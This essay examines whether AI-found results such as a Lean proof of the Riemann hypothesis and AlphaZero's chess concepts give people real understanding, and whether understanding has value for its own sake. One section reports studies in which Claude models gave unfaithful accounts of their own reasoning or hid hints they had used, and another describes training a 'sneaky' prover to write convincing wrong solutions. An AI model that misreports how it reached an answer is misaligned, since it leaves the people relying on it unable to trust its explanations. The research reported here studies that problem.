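These accounts have all helped explain why a ceiling on the weighted count would imply the Riemann hypothesis, which readers can now learn in a few dozen pages. No published account yet fully explains why the ceiling holds. As of 2 December, there was no sign that any person could explain the whole argument, though a specialist working privately may know more than anyone has written down.

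Experts took about two weeks to unpack the quasi-Riemann proof, so twelve days is not a long time to be stuck. The obstacle seems to be the number of subjects involved rather than an alien way of thinking. Koberda and Kontorovich's estimate of three to five years for one deep piece of mathematics would be discouraging if one person had to learn all the subjects. But a group could divide the work, as physicists do at the Large Hadron Collider. An expert on theta lifts could vouch for one of Naskręcki's components and an expert on Iwasawa theory for another. The experts lack an equivalent of the physicist's one-lecture outline for the hard part, which would explain why a thousand lifts in a row should control the primes up to a million.

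### Whether unreadable code is a proof

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that it was a mistake to announce that AI had proved the hypothesis. They begin by distinguishing proof from other evidence. Mathematicians often rely on one another's results, but in principle anyone can check a proof without trusting anybody else.

Yet mathematicians' written proofs have gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. Mathematicians still widely agree on them, and the standard explanation is that a good written proof could always be expanded into a formal one with every step spelled out. On that view, the formal proof is the ideal and the written one is a convenient approximation to it.

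De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the flood of formal proofs from AI should make mathematicians reconsider this ideal. Such proofs can lack the ideas that written proofs have usually supplied, which people can grasp, pass on and use to develop the subject. They therefore hold that a proof should be shareable and intelligible. They add that formal proofs can also go wrong, but their main argument would apply even if every check were perfect.

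The argument fits Duede's earlier view that opacity matters when people treat a machine's output as the finding, as they do here. It also explains why Buzzard could accept that the theorem is true and still sound dissatisfied, since he wanted the proof to help him understand why it is true.

But the Lean proof does rather well on their point about trust. Sutherland gives instructions for repeating the check, which takes a few minutes on a powerful machine with 50 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who does this is trusting a computer and a checking program rather than the word of Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. Far fewer people could check Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem for themselves, although it is in English and nobody denies that it is a proof.

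The best reply is that the certificate made the explanations possible. Experts found Alpöge's note incomprehensible and would normally have ignored it. Because the code had passed its checks, they knew there was a real argument to find, and they had a complete text to search. Also, if a proof had to be intelligible by definition, it would be unclear whether the Riemann hypothesis was proved when the first specialist understood the last component or when ten did.

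De Toffoli and Duede could accept most of this. They could say that the explanations show how much was missing on 20 November, and that mathematicians might reasonably withhold the word "proof" until somebody has supplied what was missing. The remaining disagreement would then be mostly about that word. "Empty" still seems wrong for a result that other theorems already depend on and that has given number theorists a new approach to their most famous problem, even if they are still learning it.

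### A readable draft with a gap

On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted another attempt at the same theorem, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo had written it without AI, reportedly over twelve years (Aigner, 2026, *Riemann und die Maschine*). The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Vakil had planned to wait another year before making it public, but posted it early because of Alpöge's announcement.

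About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the draft that they found with the help of different AI models. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean in a public project. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed. A long draft can contain many errors that its author could easily repair, but the serious problem was one step on which the entire argument rested. The project's participants showed that this step was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone who could justify it would have proved the theorem.

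Masullo's draft had the qualities that De Toffoli and Duede look for and that Alpöge's correct but unreadable code lacked. A person wrote it for other people, explained the ideas in ordinary mathematical language, and could answer questions. An expert reader spent months on it. The draft shows that a readable proof can still be incorrect, and its important error was found by a kind of checking that does not require a reader to find the argument convincing. It would be unfair to treat the draft as a failed publication, since Masullo himself regarded it as far from ready.

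The same gap can exist between a formal proof and a written account of it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's earlier result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI had released a written proof and a Lean proof, and the paper showed that the two did not correspond, so readers of the written proof were not studying the argument that Lean had checked.

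Alpöge avoided that problem by publishing no written proof, but everyone who explains his code now faces it. Lean has confirmed the theorem but not Rubinstein's 265 pages or Adriazola's 73, much of which AI systems drafted. A guide could misstate one of the thirteen hypotheses and leave its readers with a clear but mistaken idea of why the theorem is true. Naskręcki's links to the code make such errors easier to catch. Anyone could check a guide more thoroughly by translating it into Lean, as people did with Masullo's 940-page draft, and Rubinstein's guide is much shorter. That would show whether the guide is correct, but not whether its readers had learned anything lasting.

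## Whether AI explanations give people real understanding

Researchers have tried three ways of helping people understand what a machine has found. They can look inside the model for the concepts it uses and teach people those. They can replace the model with a formula short enough to study. Or they can have a model write an explanation or act as a tutor, as the people explaining the Riemann proof have done. A written explanation is by far the easiest to get, but it can leave people thinking they understand when they don't.

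### Teaching chess champions what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program, plays far better than any person, so it may use ideas that no person has. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find some of these ideas and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

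AlphaZero's network turns each position into thousands of numbers, and the researchers treat a concept as a list of weights for those numbers. They multiply each number by its weight and add up the results to score the position for that concept. To find a concept without naming it in advance, they had AlphaZero search ahead from a position and compared the line of play it preferred with one it rejected. They looked for weights v that satisfied v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every move, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers for the preferred and rejected lines. If the score measured how active White's pieces are, for example, this condition would mean that the preferred line keeps them at least as active as the rejected line does. Many lists of weights met the condition, so they chose the one with the smallest total size, in which most weights are zero.

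Most of the concepts they found this way were useless or familiar. To find teachable ones, they collected positions that fitted each concept and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of them. They kept the concept only if the weaker version then did better on the rest of the positions, which removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. To find new ones, they kept only the concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of those left.

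Each grandmaster worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles for each concept. They then studied AlphaZero's best line for each puzzle, without any name or description of the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
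|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper prints the last two changes as 16 and 6, but the figures here are calculated from its counts. The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, but the results by concept imply one of at least 0.3. Even with that larger error, luck alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

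With only four participants, the study shows that such learning may be possible but not how often it would happen. It also had no control group, so it can't establish whether the concepts caused the improvement. After seeing several of AlphaZero's strange moves, the grandmasters may simply have started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players this experienced are less prone to it. They had already made the relevant comparison with their student networks, which learned more from positions that shared a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. They could have made the same comparison with people by showing a few grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to random positions.

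It is also unclear how much the grandmasters understood. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreats to the same square. The detour seems to waste time, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, White would be losing. A person can follow this explanation, and it answers a what-if question. But Schut and colleagues could describe the general concept only vaguely, and they admit their description may be incomplete. In terms of Hills's list, the grandmasters could handle some new cases, but nobody could fully explain the concept in their own words.

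*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the early layers of another chess network encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but the deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. People therefore have the most to learn from the deeper layers, but the fewest familiar ideas to help them do so.

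Biologists have begun to use similar methods. Elana Simon and James Zou at Stanford University broke down the activity of ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences, into thousands of simpler features. Many matched known biology, such as binding sites. One feature that detected a known motif also picked out a protein that a standard database had not labeled with that motif, and a second database confirmed the omission. In January 2026 the company Goodfire reported something closer to a discovery. It found that a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood relied heavily on the fragments' lengths, which researchers had not used as a sign of the disease. Biologists still have to find out why the lengths differ.

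### Replacing a network with a formula

Ordinary regression starts with the form of an equation, such as a straight line, and finds the numbers that make it best fit the data. Symbolic regression finds the form as well. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) used it to recover Newton's law of gravity from the movements of bodies in the solar system.

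The researchers had thirty years of NASA data on 31 bodies, consisting of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, at half-hour intervals. Searching for a formula directly would have taken too long, so they first trained a neural network to predict how each body accelerates. One part of the network calculated an influence between each pair of bodies, and each body had an adjustable number that determined how much it resisted that influence. After training, the predicted accelerations were off by about 0.2 per cent. The adjustable numbers were within about 9 per cent of the true masses on average, although nobody had supplied the masses.

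The researchers then took 500 examples of the influence the network calculated between two bodies. A program called PySR built formulas for it from the masses, the distances and the four operations of arithmetic. It tried more than a hundred million formulas and favoured those that gained a lot of accuracy for little extra complexity. The highest-scoring formula was Newton's law, in which the pull between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r². When the researchers replaced that part of the network with this formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6 per cent.

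The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network, whose predictions drifted after a few months. It shows that doubling the distance between two bodies divides the pull by four, which nobody could read from the network's weights. As with the pendulum, the formula extends to conditions outside the data. Lemos and colleagues point out that it can describe the motion of galaxies, while the network can't.

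They had to supply a lot to get this result. They built in Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and his third, that two bodies pull on each other equally, so the network did not have to learn either. They also assumed that gravity works the same way in every place and direction, put distances on a logarithmic scale, and gave PySR the distance between the bodies already calculated. They argue that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions of this kind. *Celestial Machine Learning* (Khoo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) recovered the elliptical orbit of Mars from Kepler's tables with similar help. In two of the experiments, the researchers transformed the angles in the data or narrowed the range of formulas to search.

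In both cases, physicists knew which quantities mattered and recognised the answer when they saw it. A superintelligence could choose the quantities itself, but people would then have to learn what they meant before the formula was useful to them. And if Winsberg is right about protein folding, there may be no short formula to find.

### Training models to write solutions that others can check

Language models can write out their reasoning, but training can make it hard to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained an OpenAI model on school arithmetic problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It solved more of them, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became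 slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

To prevent this, they train two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, earns a reward in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. After each round, a new verifier trains on solutions from all the rounds so far, including the sneaky ones. To keep earning rewards, the helpful prover has to write solutions that a weaker model can distinguish from increasingly convincing incorrect ones.

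The human judges took no part in the training, but as it continued, they also found the helpful solutions easier to judge. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the untrained model's and much more often correct. But *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, about 60 per cent compared with 80 per cent. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax.

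Kim and Lee avoid losing accuracy in making solutions checkable by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a weak verifier can check it. The translated solutions were correct 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.0 per cent for the originals and 22.3 per cent for a single model that they trained using roughly Kirchner's method. They did not test the translations on people. If the two-model approach works on harder problems, a superintelligence could make discoveries by any method, and a translator could explain them.

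The gap in ability between humans and a superintelligence may be too wide for that. Kirchner and colleagues' contest worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power but became unstable at a ten-thousandth, though they say better settings might have helped. Humans may be even further behind. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that each step of a solution can seem to follow from the last while the text leaves out a critical step that only a stronger model can fill in.

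The judges also only had to decide whether the arithmetic was right, which does not require understanding it, just as checking a proof in Lean does not require understanding the proof. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify an answer, from explainability, which is an account of how the model reasoned. They note that a model can have either without the other.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

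Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its answer. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network approximated the total, while another computed the last digit, 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned this explanation from what people had written about addition, separately from how it learned to add.

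In another test that year, Anthropic included hints to the answer in its questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

A model's false claim that it added two numbers by carrying the 1 does no harm to someone who wants to learn arithmetic. The method is correct, and a child could learn it from the model as well as from a teacher. A valid proof can likewise show people why a theorem is true, however a machine found it. Human mathematicians also leave out most of the guesses and dead ends that led to their proofs.

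A false explanation for a prediction can do a lot of harm. In 2018 researchers found that networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays could identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, and often did worse at hospitals they had not trained on. Suppose such a system attributed a pneumonia diagnosis to a faint shadow in the left lung, when the diagnosis was really based on signs that the image came from a hospital with many pneumonia patients. A doctor would have all the concepts she needs to follow this explanation, and the diagnosis may even be right. But she would be wrong about what would change the diagnosis, and might go on trusting the system in a hospital where it fails.

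Many scientific explanations fall between these cases. If a superintelligence says that a drug works by blocking a certain enzyme, this may be true even if the system chose the drug for some other reason. Pharmacologists could breed mice without the enzyme and see whether the drug still had an effect. Faithfulness therefore matters most when people cannot test an explanation themselves, as with the predicted safety of a nuclear waste store.

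### Illusions of understanding

Even a true and faithful explanation can leave people thinking they understand more than they do. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), anthropologist Lisa Messeri and cognitive scientist Molly Crockett argue that scientists who use AI are vulnerable to this. According to HealthExec's *3 ‘illusions,’ 3 ‘visions’ that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid*, they reviewed about 100 papers, books and other works, and worry that scientists will "produce more but understand less".

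Messeri and Crockett's *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* describes three illusions. In the illusion of explanatory depth, scientists mistake what the AI knows for what they know themselves, much as Keil's subjects thought they understood helicopters better than they did. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are investigating every promising question, but they investigate only those that suit AI tools. Huxley's *AI traps and illusions scientists urge not to trust artificial intelligence* gives the example of researchers who use AI in place of human subjects and so neglect the behaviour it can't model. In the illusion of objectivity, scientists think an AI tool has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and the choices of the people who built it.

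Messeri and Crockett make an argument and did not run an experiment on scientists. But anyone can test for the illusion of depth by comparing how much people think they have learned with what they can do. If smooth prose hides the difficult steps, as Tao fears, it probably makes the illusion worse.

### What students learned from AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The pupils practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, which used material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The rest had only their textbooks and notes. Everyone then took a test without AI.

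KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with GPT Base solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127 per cent more. On the test, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had practised without AI, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. Yet pupils with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the test than they had. This is strong evidence for an illusion of understanding, at least among teenagers.

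Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments in which 10,462 adults learned about a topic from either an AI summary or ordinary web links, then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used AI developed shallower knowledge, even when both groups had seen the same facts. In one experiment, 1,501 readers who did not know the source of the advice found the AI group's advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). Melumad and Yun think this happens because people who read a summary do not have to find and combine the information themselves.

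Hills's list includes explaining something in one's own words, so the participants' advice is a reasonable measure of understanding. But PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants received the same pay however good their advice was. People who cared about the topic might have read the summaries more actively.

Newer studies are more favourable to AI. In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education and found 52 with strong causal evidence. Students were more likely to learn when they used AI to understand new material than when they used it to produce their work, although neither use helped consistently. In one trial, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic. Those with AI knew more than those without it, immediately and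 a week later. The gains lasted better among students who used AI mainly for explanations than among those who used it to draft an essay. But the students chose how to use it, and the better students may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

The review also includes evidence that withholding the answer, as GPT Tutor did, isn't always better. In a trial with 199 American college students, those who got the answer and an explanation immediately did better on a later test than those who first had to work through encouragement and hints. In another trial, 50 student teachers in Germany analysed physics data with either a chatbot or a spreadsheet. Those with the chatbot enjoyed it more and thought it more effective, but learned no more, the same mismatch between feeling and learning as in Turkey. None of the studies shows whether any gains last for months or years.

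### How far this applies to scientists

None of these experiments tested scientists on a new discovery. Scientists have far more background knowledge than a fifteen-year-old and usually care more about the subject, so they should be better at noticing what they don't understand. They can also spend years on one result. The grandmasters are more comparable to scientists than the schoolchildren are, and they seem to have learned something from a machine that gave no verbal explanations. Today's AI systems are also much better at explaining than GPT-4, which the Turkish pupils used.

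But scientists are under pressure to publish, and an AI that does their analysis gives them the same shortcut that GPT Base gave the pupils. Expertise may not protect them. In an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026, 52 programmers, most of them junior, learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, and those without one scored 67 per cent. Those who had asked the assistant to explain the concepts did better than those who had let it write the code.

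The pupils also had a teacher who understood the mathematics and could correct them. If a superintelligence explained something that no person had understood before, nobody could tell readers they had misunderstood it.

### Solving new problems unaided

Researchers could test whether an AI's explanation improves understanding by giving it to one group of specialists, while another group spends the same time with only the result and its supporting data or proof. At least a week later, each person would work alone, without AI, on problems that the explanation should help with but does not mention, and would also predict their own score. The difference between the groups' scores would show how much the explanation had helped, and the difference between the predicted and actual scores would show how much people had overestimated their understanding.

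The problems should include some where the obvious answer is wrong. For example, readers of the guides to the Riemann proof could explain where the argument fails for a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described in 1936. This function has much the same symmetry as the zeta function, but some of its zeros are off the line. Someone who had only memorised the proof's outline might think the proof worked for it too. For a new drug, doctors could predict which patients it would not help, then check their predictions against trial results that neither they nor the AI had seen.

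A group could also take the test together if each member understood a different part of the explanation. If the group failed, it might pass with a different explanation, so researchers would have to try several before concluding that people could not understand the result.

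## Whether understanding is valuable for its own sake

If specialists failed every such test but the superintelligence's medicines still worked, it would not be obvious what anyone had lost. Understanding normally helps people predict, repair and invent things, but here the superintelligence would do all that for them. They would have lost something only if understanding has intrinsic value, meaning value for its own sake.

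Plato asked a similar question about knowledge. In the *Meno*, Socrates points out that a traveller with a true belief about which road leads to Larissa will get there just as surely as one who knows the way. Plato's answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* reviews, is that knowledge is more stable than mere true belief. If the road seems to start in the wrong direction, the traveller who merely believes may turn back, while the one who knows will carry on. This makes knowledge more useful on the journey, but it gives no reason to think that the traveller who knew the way has anything the other lacks once both have reached Larissa.

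### Good coffee from a bad machine

Many philosophers define knowledge as a true belief from a reliable source. In *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (2003), Linda Zagzebski argues that reliability cannot explain why knowledge is better than true belief. A reliable espresso machine is worth having because espresso is good. But if two cups taste the same, the one from the reliable machine is no better than the one from a machine that usually ruins the coffee. Likewise, a true belief is no better for having come from a reliable process. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of having the truth seems to swamp any value its source could add.

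Goldman replied to this comparison that a reliable machine will probably make another good cup tomorrow, but this is again a point about usefulness. It also suggests that people who believed whatever a perfectly reliable superintelligence told them would have all the value that knowledge offers.

Zagzebski thinks the problem comes from treating a belief as a product, like coffee made by a machine. Believing is more like an act, which can be better or worse because of its motive. Someone who reaches the truth because she cares about it and thinks well deserves credit. People who received their beliefs ready-made would seem to deserve less.

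Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), concluded that philosophers should be asking about the value of understanding rather than knowledge. Suppose a woman glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but most philosophers would say she doesn't know the time, because she was right by luck. Knowledge must therefore also rule out this kind of luck, and Kvanvig could find no value in that extra requirement. A lucky true belief about the time would help the woman catch a train just as well as knowledge would. In a review of the book, DePaul and Grimm (2007) call a thing distinctively valuable if each of its essential parts adds something to its value. On Kvanvig's view, understanding meets this standard and knowledge doesn't, because understanding adds a valuable grasp of how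 a set of true beliefs fit together.

The philosopher Berit Brogaard objects that Kvanvig unfairly compares understanding a whole subject with knowing a single fact. Knowing a whole subject, such as the history of Rome, also requires seeing how its facts fit together, so Brogaard doubts that understanding a subject is any better than knowing it. The objection has some force, but it is partly about which word to use. People who took each of a superintelligence's findings on trust would not see how the facts fit together, whether that is called knowledge or understanding.

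### Understanding as an achievement

Duncan Pritchard, who told the story of the boy and the burned house, has a more direct argument for intrinsic value. He defends it in several works, including *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value* (2009), and it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Achievements are valuable for their own sake.
2. Understanding something is a cognitive achievement.
3. Understanding is therefore valuable for its own sake.

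Pritchard defines an achievement as a success that comes about because of someone's ability. *Achievements, Luck and Value* (2010) describes a skilful archer who aims well and hits the target, but only because a freak gust blows the arrow off course and a second gust blows it back. The hit is not an achievement, because it is explained by luck.

Pritchard supports the first premise by comparing two lives that feel the same to the people living them. In one, a person has a good marriage and succeeds at work. In the other, the marriage is based on a lie that never comes out, and colleagues secretly cover for the person's failings. He expects readers to prefer the first life, and since the two feel the same, he concludes that achievements have value beyond what they lead to.

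However, the second person in the example has no real achievements and the people around them are also deceiving them, so readers may be reacting to the deception. Someone who relied openly on a superintelligence would not be deceived in this way. A fairer comparison is between someone who solves a problem and someone who knowingly looks up the answer. Many people would still prefer to solve it themselves, but probably less strongly.

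Easy successes are also a problem for the first premise. Raising an arm is a success due to ability, but nobody thinks it is especially valuable. Pritchard therefore requires that the success involve either a high level of skill or a serious obstacle. A champion golfer's simple putt qualifies because it is simple only for someone so good, and raising an arm qualifies if the arm is badly injured.

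This repair makes the second premise harder to defend. Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, imagine Lauren finding that her tumble-dryer stopped because someone unplugged it. She now understands why it stopped, but she needed no great skill and overcame no real obstacle. By contrast, working out why a version of string theory needs exactly eleven dimensions would have taken great skill. So only some understanding is an achievement in Pritchard's sense. Whiting, in *Epistemic value and achievement*, likewise grants that achievements are valuable but questions whether this can explain the value of understanding.

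Pritchard's discussion of wicked achievements is more helpful for thinking about superintelligence. Having his rivals murdered in 1934 took skill and required Hitler to overcome obstacles, but few people would call his success valuable. One of Pritchard's suggestions is that an achievement always has some value, which other things can outweigh. He compares it to burning a Turner painting because nothing else will save a child's life, which is right even though something precious is lost. If human understanding has this kind of value, a patient who is right to take the new drug can also be right to regret that nobody understands it.

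### Dust on a desk

Some understanding is hard to get but seems worthless. In *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, Grimm (2008) imagines a desk with 53 specks of dust on it and asks whether anyone has a reason to count them just for the sake of the truth. Kvanvig and the philosopher Michael Lynch think that even the most trivial truth has a little value, which people ignore because life is short and they have better things to do. Grimm replies that an immortal with nothing else to do would still have no reason to count the dust.

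His example is about truth, but it can be adapted to understanding. Suppose a physicist spends a year working out how draughts, static charge and past dusting left each speck of dust where it is. This takes great skill, so her success counts as an achievement under Pritchard's stricter definition. She can also answer many what-if questions about the dust. If difficulty were what made understanding valuable, hers would be worth about as much as an understanding of how stars form that was equally difficult to reach, which is very hard to believe.

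In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, Treanor discusses a similar contrast, between the distance separating two grains of sand and the fact that stars form when clouds of hydrogen collapse under gravity. Philosophers often take such pairs to show that people want important truths, not just more truth. Treanor replies that the statement about stars may contain more truth than the one about sand, even though each is a single sentence.

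Carter and Gordon explain the difference by the breadth of the subject. They think intrinsic value belongs to a rich understanding of a wide subject, such as electromagnetism, a period of history or a type of cancer. A person who has it can easily answer many what-if questions and quickly see where a new fact belongs. Understanding a single fact is valuable when it draws on this wider understanding, as an oncologist's grasp of a surprising trial result does. Lauren can notice the plug without understanding electricity. The physicist's general understanding of how air moves may be valuable, but a year at one desk adds little to it.

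If this view is right, people lose almost nothing of intrinsic value when a single result baffles them. A cardiologist who understands the heart well loses little when nobody can explain how one new heart drug works. The loss would become serious if so many results were baffling that nobody understood how the heart worked any more. Counting unexplained results would therefore be the wrong way to measure the loss. Understanding the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples may have little intrinsic value, whereas an explanation of why the Riemann hypothesis is true would change how people understand prime numbers in general.

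### Two worlds with the same cures

Another way to test whether understanding has intrinsic value is to imagine losing it while keeping everything it is good for. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross used a similar thought experiment in *The Right and the Good* (1930), where he counted knowledge among the few things that are good in themselves, alongside pleasure, virtue and justice. He asked readers to imagine two universes with equal virtue and pleasure, with people in one understanding the laws of nature much better. He thought nobody could doubt that this universe was better.

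Ross's description doesn't mention the practical benefits of understanding, so a reader may be adding them without noticing. A stricter test would compare two worlds a century into superintelligent science. In both, doctors cure the same diseases with the same drugs, and people enjoy their lives equally and hold the same true beliefs, including beliefs about why the drugs work. People in the first world grasp the explanations, while people in the second can recite them but, whenever anything changes, have to ask a machine that always answers correctly and at once.

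Keeping the beliefs the same takes some effort, because people in the first world can work out what would happen if a molecule were slightly different, and so seem able to form true beliefs that people in the second cannot form by themselves. Sullivan, who thinks that understanding takes the same kind of ability as knowledge, might doubt that the worlds could differ in understanding alone. But Grimm's *The Value of Understanding* (2011) cites a Lewis Carroll story in which a tortoise has knowledge without understanding. The tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. Achilles gets him to write down, as a further truth, that if the premises are true then the conclusion must be. The tortoise agrees and writes it in a notebook, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. He could fill the notebook with such truths and be no nearer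 to following the argument. People in the second world would likewise believe truths about what follows from what without seeing for themselves that it follows.

The condition that both worlds contain equal pleasure is odd too. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared the moment when an explanation makes sense to an orgasm. For the pleasures to match, people in the second world would need to have this feeling about explanations they had not grasped. This can happen, since believers in astrology feel it when the stars seem to explain a bad week.

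Philosophers disagree about which of these worlds is better for the people in it because they disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain matter, so they must judge the worlds equally good for the people in them. They can add that people who understand more usually enjoy more, but the comparison excludes that benefit by design.

On a desire-based theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. On this view, someone in the second world who wants to understand the immune system, and wrongly believes that she does, is worse off than her counterpart in the first, even if she never finds out. Her neighbour, who only wants to stay healthy, has lost nothing. Each generation might include more people like the neighbour. Strogatz conceded that the lack of insight might eventually stop bothering people, and on the simplest desire-based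 theory the loss would end when they stopped caring. Some desire theorists avoid this result by asking what people would want if they were fully informed. But someone who has never understood anything difficult may have to do so to know what it is like, and the experience might change what she wants as well as inform her.

Grimm examines a related proposal, based on Kvanvig's later work, that understanding is valuable because it satisfies a natural desire to make sense of things. He wonders whether people may instead have this desire because making sense of the world is good. He also points out that people want to actually make sense of the world, not just feel that they have. Astrologers, for example, feel real satisfaction but lack the understanding they wanted.

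An objective-list theory holds that certain things, such as friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. It is the theory most likely to favour the first world, but if people can get knowledge from testimony, both worlds have the same amount of knowledge, so the list would have to include understanding as a separate item. Anyone who includes it would have to explain why it belongs there when, for example, a good memory for train times does not. They would also have to say how much it counts, since someone could include understanding and still value a year of good health more than an understanding of all of biology.

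### Whether the intuition is really about usefulness

Many readers will feel that the first world is better, whatever their theory, but this feeling may be a poor guide. Understanding has always been useful, because people who understood their tools and their bodies could cope better when something went wrong. Readers who are told that the machine always answers correctly may not quite believe it, and may be thinking of the day it breaks down. Grimm accepts that practical benefits plausibly explain much of people's interest in understanding, and that there is more room to doubt that they value it for purely intellectual reasons. Gopnik suggested that people evolved to enjoy explanations because the enjoyment leads them to learn about causes, much as sexual pleasure leads them to have children.

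Many people are also curious about things that are no use to them, such as, in Goldman's example, why the dinosaurs went extinct. This is weaker evidence than it looks that understanding is valuable for its own sake, because curiosity that evolved for its usefulness would extend to useless things too, just as the taste for sweetness extends to sweeteners with no calories.

The suspicion that people value understanding only because it has been useful weakens their intuition as evidence that understanding is valuable for its own sake, but it is not evidence against that view. Parents presumably love their children because such love helped their ancestors' children survive, and hardly anyone infers that it matters only for that reason. If an evolutionary origin discredited a value, it would discredit most of what people care about, perhaps including pleasure.

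Familiarity may distort the answer as well. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether people would plug themselves into a machine that gave them any experiences they liked. Most readers say no, which suggests they care about more than how life feels. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to suppose they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave it. About half said they would stay. They may simply have preferred the life they had. If so, people today would tend to favour a world in which humans understand science, and people who had grown up in a world without that understanding might favour theirs.

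### What a learner keeps when the AI did the finding

Suppose the machine in the second world taught people to understand its results. Whether this understanding would be worth as much as the kind people reach on their own depends partly on how much the learner still has to work out.

Alison Hills, whose list of abilities has served as a test of understanding, doubts that people can gain much understanding by taking someone's word. In one of her examples from ethics, Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend whether it is wrong to eat meat. The friend says it is, and Eleanor believes her. Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she cannot say why, and she could not judge a similar question for herself. Kenneth Boyd replies that some understanding is easy enough to pass on by testimony, as when someone who knows about wiring is told what caused a fire.

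Hills and Boyd can agree about difficult subjects. A pupil who takes Newton's second law, F = ma, on trust may fail every problem that needs it. If she later succeeds, the teacher deserves thanks, but she is the one who can now work out what a heavier trolley will do. An AI tutor could choose the right example and notice each mistake, but it could not grasp the law for her.

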